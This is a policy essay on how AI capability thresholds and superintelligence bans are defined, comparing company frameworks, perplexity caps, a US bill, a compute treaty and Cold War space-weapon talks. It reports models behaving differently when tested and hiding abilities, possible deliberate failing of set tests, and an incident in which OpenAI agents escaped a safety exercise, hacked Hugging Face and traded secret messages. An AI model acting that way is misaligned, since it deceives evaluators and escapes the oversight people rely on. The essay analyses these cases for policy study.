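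| Meta | automates a complete break-in to a well-protected company network, far more cheaply or quickly than attackers can now | How much cheaper or quicker |

Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, describes a scenario that would lead to it, and names the skills the scenario requires. For a complete break-in, a model would need to reliably solve complex hacking challenges at a professional level. Testers then have a specific skill to look for. Legislators who want to regulate by capability need the same kind of detail, and a US bill on superintelligence tries to provide it by listing precursor traits.

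### From a test score to a danger

A model can score well on a test about a dangerous task without being much help to someone carrying it out. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam on laboratory problems, twice the average for expert virologists. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models of that generation helped beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of biology tasks, against 7% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

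The trial is good evidence against treating exam scores as a measure of danger, but it does not show that models are harmless. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those tested. The trial also tested beginners, whereas CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that already have scientists.

Jackson and colleagues propose to bridge the gap with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which each step's probability depends on the steps before it. As an invented example, suppose an attacker tries to break into a company by phishing, which means sending deceptive messages. If 20% of the messages get past the company's filter, staff click on 10% of those, and half of the clicks let the attacker in, the attack succeeds with 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, of messages. A model that writes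 more convincing messages might double the click rate and so double the risk. If the company then halved the share of messages that pass its filter, the risk would return to 1%, although the model would be just as capable.

A capability test measures only one of those steps. The others depend on attackers and defenders, and few companies keep track of them. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for monitoring risk factors outside the model. Regulators have no ready method to offer either. The European Union's code of practice for the largest models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no agreement on what that means. One reason is that the methods used for nuclear plants assume engineers can list the ways a system may fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose model.

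### Tests that models outgrow

A test that separates strong models from weak ones may stop doing so within a year or two. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show further improvement.

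Flaws in a test can also set a ceiling below 100%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

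Saturation matters more in tests of dangerous skills than in other tests. As long as models fail such a test, their developer has evidence that they lack the skill. A model that passes removes that evidence, but it hasn't been shown to have the skill, because the real task is usually harder than the test. The developer then has to invent a harder test or run slow and costly studies with people. A law that named a test and a pass mark would go out of date, much as the American export limits on computers did.

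*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring progress, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A rise from 80% to 85% might reflect a small improvement or a large one, depending on how hard the remaining problems are. This is a serious problem for a threshold defined by the speed of progress, but matters little for one that only separates more capable models from less capable ones.

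### Behaviour under test

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that models can behave differently when tested, so a low score may misrepresent what a model would do in ordinary use, even if the test is well designed. Stelling and colleagues list models hiding their abilities among the reasons managing AI risk differs from managing risk in older industries. Meta acknowledges in its framework that deception could make test results unreliable. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after other disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It also described these models as the strongest at cyber tasks that it had released.

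Developers can allow for this by setting thresholds with a safety margin and by monitoring models after release. Such monitoring was rare in the 2025 frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring released models for new kinds of risk.

### Who decides that a line is crossed

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had crossed one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic (2026) said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

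Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR (2026) had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. Readers could not check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster.

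Measuring such a speed-up is hard even with full access. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Progress can therefore double in speed because researchers have found a better method, so an evaluator has to establish the cause as well as the pace. The choice of threshold also matters, since a doubling may be enough to concern Anthropic but is well short of the fivefold acceleration that OpenAI's framework requires.

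Anthropic wrote the threshold, held the evidence, decided how much of it to publish and announced the result. Including expected acceleration is useful because a company that waits for proof may be too late to prepare. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they could repeat a test, and another company with the same data might have reached the opposite conclusion. Anthropic also had fairly little to lose by declaring the threshold crossed. According to GovAI, crossing it commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. If the company had to halt training instead, it would have much more reason to dispute the evidence.

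Most companies' frameworks leave the decision to the company itself. According to Stelling and colleagues, the frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. None promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let them consider what competitors were doing. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If several companies reasoned this way, each could use the others' weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own.

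Anthropic has since proposed to let outsiders see more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power. It plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance for such work. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

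### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI has proposed a measure that would be harder to outgrow than a set of exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. When a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

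*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might have given each token a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

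Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. OpenAI measures it on a collection of its own internal source code, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reported that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. At about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

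Pachocki favours perplexity because he thinks that pretraining creates a model's intelligence and later methods mostly harness it, so a measure of pretraining should track what matters most. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

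On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built a wider proposal on this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, but they do not propose a value, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

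Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures in his reply, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

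| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of training after pretraining. A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

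The figures would also be easy to manipulate. Kaplan points out that the way a company trains its model, or formats the test, can change the measured loss. Under a cap, a company would want its models to look worse at prediction than they are, so it might, for instance, leave some kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them later. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the figures fall, not their levels. A common test set would fix that, but companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

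A company barred from improving its pretraining would have a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the leading edge. If the same held for the top companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov acknowledges that the trend may not hold once companies put all their effort into later stages of training, so a cap might slow progress by less than that.

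These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki called for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants to combine several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give loss. Loss may be most useful as an early warning that prompts a company to run fuller tests, because a company gains less from manipulating a warning than from manipulating a cap.

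### Removing the ability itself

A developer can also respond to a dangerous capability by reducing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

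The method is especially attractive for a model like Kimi, whose weights anyone has been able to download since 4 November. Users can run such a model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers, and they can train away its refusals. Teaching it knowledge it never acquired is harder, although someone with suitable data could do it. The high remaining score suggests that much of a model's skill at hacking comes from its skill at programming, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

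It is hard to tell from the scores how much safer the filtering made Kimi. The model succeeded about a tenth less often but failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. The change could matter a lot if the extra failures were on the tasks an attacker most needs, but it may matter very little if an attacker can simply try again. A regulator who set the threshold at 85% would still have to treat the filtered model as safe and the unfiltered one as dangerous.

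## Banning superintelligence by definition

Capability thresholds usually let a developer continue under extra duties, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses people in general, not just at a few tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its wording still matters because how it is interpreted could determine whether someone goes to prison.

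### Two tests for superintelligence

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill treats a system as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

The sponsors had used looser wording three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a "broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to the usual meaning of AGI. That month a supporter's petition, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, said that OpenAI's president had just declared the AGI era under way. If that was right, the September summary would have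 covered products already on sale. Requiring a system to exceed people in most domains sets a higher bar.

How much higher depends on which people the system has to beat, and at which tasks. If cognitive performance means answering exam questions, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten expert virologists in 2025, but the evidence was much weaker if it means getting laboratory work done.

"Most domains" also requires a list of domains, and whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over which systems count as superintelligence. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks and a system beats people at 45 of them, so it is legal. If the regulator then adds 20 programming tasks and the system beats people at all of them, its total rises to 65 out of 120, or 54%, and the same system is now superintelligence.

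### The precursor traits

The bill would apply long before a system met either test, because it also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The table below includes five of them, as described by Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The right-hand column shows how a lawmaker might turn each one into a rule on behaviour.

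| Trait in the bill | Kind of trigger | A behavioural version |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Capability | Do not let an AI system develop its successor without approval |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Capability | Do not let it enter a computer without the owner's permission |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability | Do not let it give anyone such help |
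| Can deceive humans | Capability, though the worry is mostly about propensity | Do not release a system that misleads its overseers in tests |
| Can modify its own functions | Capability | Do not let it change its own code or safeguards without approval |

When they announced the bill, the sponsors also named the subverting of shutdown commands as a dangerous ability.

The bill treats deception and self-modification as capacities rather than behaviours, which makes them very broad. Nearly any chatbot can deceive a person if a user asks it to bluff in a card game or play a swindler in a story. A test of capacity cannot distinguish such chatbots from the dangerous systems, which deceive people without being asked. Self-modification, read literally, could similarly include a programming agent that rewrites its own settings file.

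The sponsors justified the bill largely by what AI systems had done. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. The agents had broken out during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A ban on the capacity to hack would have applied before the exercise began, whereas a ban on the behaviour would have applied only once the agents had broken out, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is the best argument for banning the capacity. But such a ban treats a model that hacks on its own initiative the same as one that only helps a bank test its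 defences.

### Forbidden acts and penalties

The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, and it counts use inside a company as deployment. This closes a gap, because a law that applied only on release would let a company use an unreleased powerful model for months to speed up its own research.

Possession is the broadest of the four acts. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still scored 81% on a hacking test after Moonshot's filtering. A researcher who knows about that score and keeps a copy on a university server might well possess a banned system. The word "fund" could also cover an investor who never handles the software.

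Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, Cappelletti reported. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, they promise a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The penalties would also apply to attempts to get around the ban.

According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and ignore it. A developer who suspected that a new model could automate AI research, and kept training it, could therefore be guilty without having wanted that result. This standard is sensible where the danger is clear. But developers learn of risks through testing, so a company's lawyers might advise it to run fewer tests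 unless the law also required them.

A separate part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same compute threshold as in the EU's AI Act. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would prolong the pause. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

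### Whether the ban covers today's models

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built, and his main evidence comes from its sponsors. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Each phrase closely matches a trait on the bill's list.

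A court would look at the statute and the evidence, and would not be bound by a press release. The evidence on hacking seems strong enough, given the July incident. Whether the evidence on AI research is strong enough depends on how the court reads the statute. Schlangen concedes that the doubling in pace METR estimated at Anthropic might or might not amount to "greatly" accelerating research. He thinks "automate" is easier to prove because it needs no adverb. But "automate" could mean automating any part of the research, in which case an ordinary coding assistant qualifies, or automating the whole process, in which case a company could stay within the law by keeping a few people involved.

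The sponsors could reply that the breadth is deliberate and that they do want to stop the leading companies, but this would be hard to reconcile with Casar's hopes for medical breakthroughs and his assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The pause on new training would leave existing models in use, whereas a ban on possessing them would not. Under the milder scheme suggested in the one-page summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and order the destruction only of superintelligence. However, Kimi's remaining score shows that dangerous capabilities are difficult to remove.

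Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI) and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this subject might attract some Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A skinny bill would avoid the problems with deception and self-modification, but its scope would depend entirely on how "automate or greatly accelerate" is interpreted. It might work better as a rule on conduct, such as a ban on letting AI systems run experiments on their own successors without a named person's approval. Inspectors could then ask to see the records companies keep of who approved what.

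### How much vagueness a ban can bear

Some people who favour stricter regulation think the bill goes too far, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute proposed an alternative, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed certain systems, and would ban only the most dangerous.

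Supporters answer that the alternative to an imperfect ban is to trust the companies. Casar argues that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments that reflect its own tolerance for risk. The sponsors also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, so the bill would hold them to those promises. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

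The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has the most direct reply on the definition itself. He argues that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Resistbot's petition relays both points. Yampolskiy and the petition are right about law in general, since judges apply words such as "reasonable" and "dangerous" every day, usually with the help of experts.

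But the bill would use the same broad words for both licensing and criminal punishment. A vague standard is tolerable in licensing, where a department reviews a company's plan and decides in advance whether it may go ahead, because a company that is unsure can ask. American courts, though, can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and "any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence" looks vulnerable unless the six traits are a complete list. Vague wording does the least harm when it has few legal consequences. A Senate bill from 2025, which congress.wiki reproduces, used the idea of superintelligence only to direct research. Its testing programme would have helped Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and would have drawn up options as drastic as nationalisation.

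Britain has a similar proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's help, so this one probably has little chance for now. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), ControlAI's head, Miotti, wants governments to act at once instead of waiting for another warning shot. Both bills grew out of the fear that increasingly powerful systems are escaping human control, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

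### Defining the thing by its outcome

The second test in the American bill, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, has a problem that more expert witnesses would not solve. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* objects that a law applies too late if it identifies what it forbids only by the result. The essay adds that society can survive a court's mistakes about ordinary crimes, such as tragically ruling a murder manslaughter, but nobody could correct a mistake about extinction.

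The bill is somewhat better than the proposals the essay attacks, because it applies to what a system could do rather than what it has done. The improvement is small in practice, because no laboratory can safely test whether a system is able to overthrow humanity. A prosecutor would have to argue from lesser abilities, such as hacking, earning money and persuading people, that the system could do the rest, and the defence would bring experts to dispute that inference. The lesser abilities would then be the real trigger, and a developer could not tell from the second test which ones count or how much of each is too much.

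The list of precursors is meant to fill that gap, and it roughly follows the advice in the lawyer's essay, which urges lawmakers to ban specific steps on the way to disaster, such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. The essay also warns that a ban might copy the EU's AI Act, which lets companies build prohibited systems as long as they don't sell or use them, and punishes violations mainly with fines. The American bill forbids development itself and includes prison among the penalties.

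The bill doesn't specify how to measure the capabilities it bans. The essay draws on arms control limits such as the ban on nuclear tests of any yield, and the line for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. An inspector can work out a missile's range, but there is no comparable unit for the ability to deceive humans. A drafter could create a measurable limit, for instance by banning any system that breaks into a specified test network in more than 5 of 100 attempts. A developer would then know whether its system complied, but it could also train the model to fail on that network, and the figure would need revising as defences changed. The essay calls for a bright line that can't be gamed. That may not be possible for AI capabilities, at least while tests become outdated as easily as they do now.

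### A treaty that caps compute instead

If nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it, a government can try to ban the means of making it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, takes this approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. A prosecutor or inspector would need to know only how many operations were used to train a model, not how intelligent it was.

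| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed under monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Holding linked chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The chip limit makes the training limit easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, perform about 6.4×10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of their top speed. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could therefore break the monitoring rule, which starts at 10²² FLOP, in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

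The treaty's compute cap is a tenth of the figure that would trigger the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, and it would stay in place until the parties agree that development can safely resume. It would have barred Meta from training its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024, which used about six times the permitted compute, and DeepSeek from training DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times the permitted compute. The treaty is more lenient than the bill about existing AI, because people could keep using current applications that are safe, while under the bill merely having a powerful model could be a crime.

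Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at the time, but acknowledged that better models or new ways of developing them could make it less effective. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much after five years as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP does at the start. The cap would have to fall a hundredfold to have the same effect, and would then cover models that small university groups can train today.

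To prevent this, the treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would need legal bans and checks on researchers as well as on chips. This would greatly restrict scientific freedom and bring back the problem of defining superintelligence, which the cap was supposed to avoid. An official deciding whether a paper on training small medical models more cheaply "advances towards superintelligence" must have some idea of what superintelligence is and which discoveries lead to it. Under the treaty, officials would have to make that judgement only about research, while under the American bill they would have to make it about every system that anyone builds, owns or pays for.

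The authors also conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The American bill would make an agreement a goal of foreign policy, partly to answer critics in the industry who reject a pause that binds only the United States. But in the week Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call reported. He also described AI as a race that the United States was winning.

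## Why space weapons were never defined

Governments have tried before to ban a dangerous technology by defining it. They have discussed limits on weapons in space for more than half a century and still do not agree on what a space weapon is.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or anywhere else in space, and it bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. *Counterspace Capabilities* (Azcárate Ortega and Samson, 2025) points out that the treaty does not clarify whether states may put conventional weapons in orbit and does not explicitly ban firing a weapon from Earth at a satellite. Governments generally read the treaty's references to "peaceful purposes" as allowing non-aggressive military uses.

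### The talks of 1978 and 1979

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to close part of this gap by negotiating limits on anti-satellite weapons (ASATs), any means of disabling or destroying a satellite. When the talks opened in Helsinki in June 1978, American experts believed the Soviet Union had twice blown up target satellites in tests, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites*. The United States was behind in this technology but was about to start flying the space shuttle.

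American officials had already struggled to decide what to give up. At a White House meeting before the talks, they agreed to seek a ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, including by electronic means in peacetime, but they also wanted to keep the right to test electronic weapons against objects in space. President Carter wrote "seems in conflict" in the margin of the US State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*.

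By the third round, in Vienna in 1979, the American delegation had a proposal that did not depend on defining a weapon. Each side would promise not to damage, destroy or change the path of the other's satellites. The Soviet delegation accepted the list of forbidden acts but wanted an exception allowing them in response to a "hostile act" by a satellite. *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (Buchheim, 1979) records that Khlestov, for the Soviet side, argued that a satellite might do something harmful within minutes or hours, while withdrawing from a treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim, the chief American negotiator, replied that he could not take seriously a monster that appeared from nowhere and devoured Cleveland in one bite. He said the United States would see such a thing being built and would have time to raise the issue.

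Later that month Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador that the exception would make the agreement "hollow", according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Either side could have legally destroyed a satellite by claiming that it had acted in a hostile way. The Soviet exception would have required the two sides to consider what a satellite was for, which the American proposal had made unnecessary.

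The preface to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI* also attributes the lack of an agreement to disputes over technical definitions and the Soviet Union's insistence that any agreement cover the shuttle. Carter's interest in such talks faded after the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In August 1981, four months after the shuttle Columbia first flew, the Soviet foreign minister proposed a treaty against all weapons in space. In a memo to the US national security adviser, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the flight had probably prompted the proposal. He thought the Soviets typically sought arms control where they saw the United States pulling ahead.

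That year the UN General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. The Soviet bloc's resolution called for a treaty against placing weapons of any type in space, and the Western group's called for a verifiable ban on anti-satellite systems. Only the Western version would cover a ground-based missile that can hit a satellite, and only the Soviet version would cover an orbiting weapon aimed at cities. According to Azcárate Ortega and Samson, the split has hindered negotiations ever since.

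### Three definitions, five objects

Russia and China returned to the Soviet approach in February 2008 with a draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space (PPWT). It defined a weapon in outer space as any device placed there and "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, in the atmosphere or on Earth, or to harm people or the parts of nature they depend on. A device counted as "placed" if it circled the Earth at least once, followed part of an orbit before leaving it, or stayed in space permanently.

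In *What is a Space Weapon?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, compared this wording with two alternatives. Philip Baines, a Canadian diplomat with technical expertise, proposed defining a space weapon by its design, as a device "specially designed or modified" to injure or kill a person, irreparably damage or destroy an object, or make a place unusable. Theresa Hitchens, then at the UN's disarmament research institute, defined space weapons by their destructive effect, as "destructive systems that operate in outer space" after being launched directly from Earth or parked in orbit.

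General Kevin Chilton, a former astronaut who led US Strategic Command, doubted that any definition of a space weapon could work. Grotto (2008), in *Gen. Chilton on a Space Weapons Treaty*, reported his example of a spacecraft that can pull alongside a satellite and pluck off its solar panels with a robotic arm. Chilton argued that if that craft is a space weapon, so is the space shuttle.

The table applies each definition, read literally, to the shuttle and four other objects.

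| Object | PPWT (2008) | Baines | Hitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched missile built to hit satellites | No, because it never enters orbit | Yes | Yes |
| Ground-launched missile-defence interceptor | No, because it never enters orbit | Yes, because its makers designed it to destroy an object | Yes, if it strikes its target in space |
| Repair satellite with a robotic arm | Only if someone built or converted it to do harm | Only if someone designed or modified it to do harm | Unclear, because it could destroy a satellite but has another job |
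| Radio jammer | Only if it is in orbit | No, because the damage is not irreparable | No, because it destroys nothing |
| Space shuttle | Only if someone built or converted it to do harm | Only if someone designed or modified it to do harm | Unclear, for the same reason as the repair satellite |

The draft PPWT's definition is too narrow because it would not have covered the ground-launched missile that China used to destroy one of its own weather satellites in January 2007. Baines's and Hitchens's definitions would cover that missile, but they would also cover interceptors that a country may want only for shooting down ballistic missiles. Baines's wording, as Krepon quotes it, doesn't mention location, so it would describe a rifle unless a treaty added where the device must be or what it must be aimed at.

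According to Azcárate Ortega and Samson, states have destroyed satellites only in tests, and have used only non-destructive methods against other countries' space systems. These include jamming satellite navigation in war zones, which has also disrupted civilian flights. Yet two of the three definitions omit jamming, while covering missiles, which no country has fired at another's satellite.

Chilton's example is the strongest objection to a definition based on capability alone, though none of the three definitions is quite that. A ban on every craft able to disable a satellite would have banned the space shuttle, much as a ban on AI that can deceive people would cover an ordinary chatbot. The PPWT's definition and Baines's avoid that result because they depend on why someone built the device. To apply either definition, a government would have to know that purpose.

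### Why purpose was hard to establish

The same hardware can often destroy both satellites and ballistic missiles. China's SC-19 missile, which destroyed a weather satellite in 2007, intercepted a ballistic missile in a 2010 test. The United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008 with a modified naval missile-defence interceptor, and India destroyed a satellite in 2019 with its own missile-defence interceptor. An engineer who examined one of these missiles could estimate how high it can fly, but not whether its owner meant to use it against satellites or missiles.

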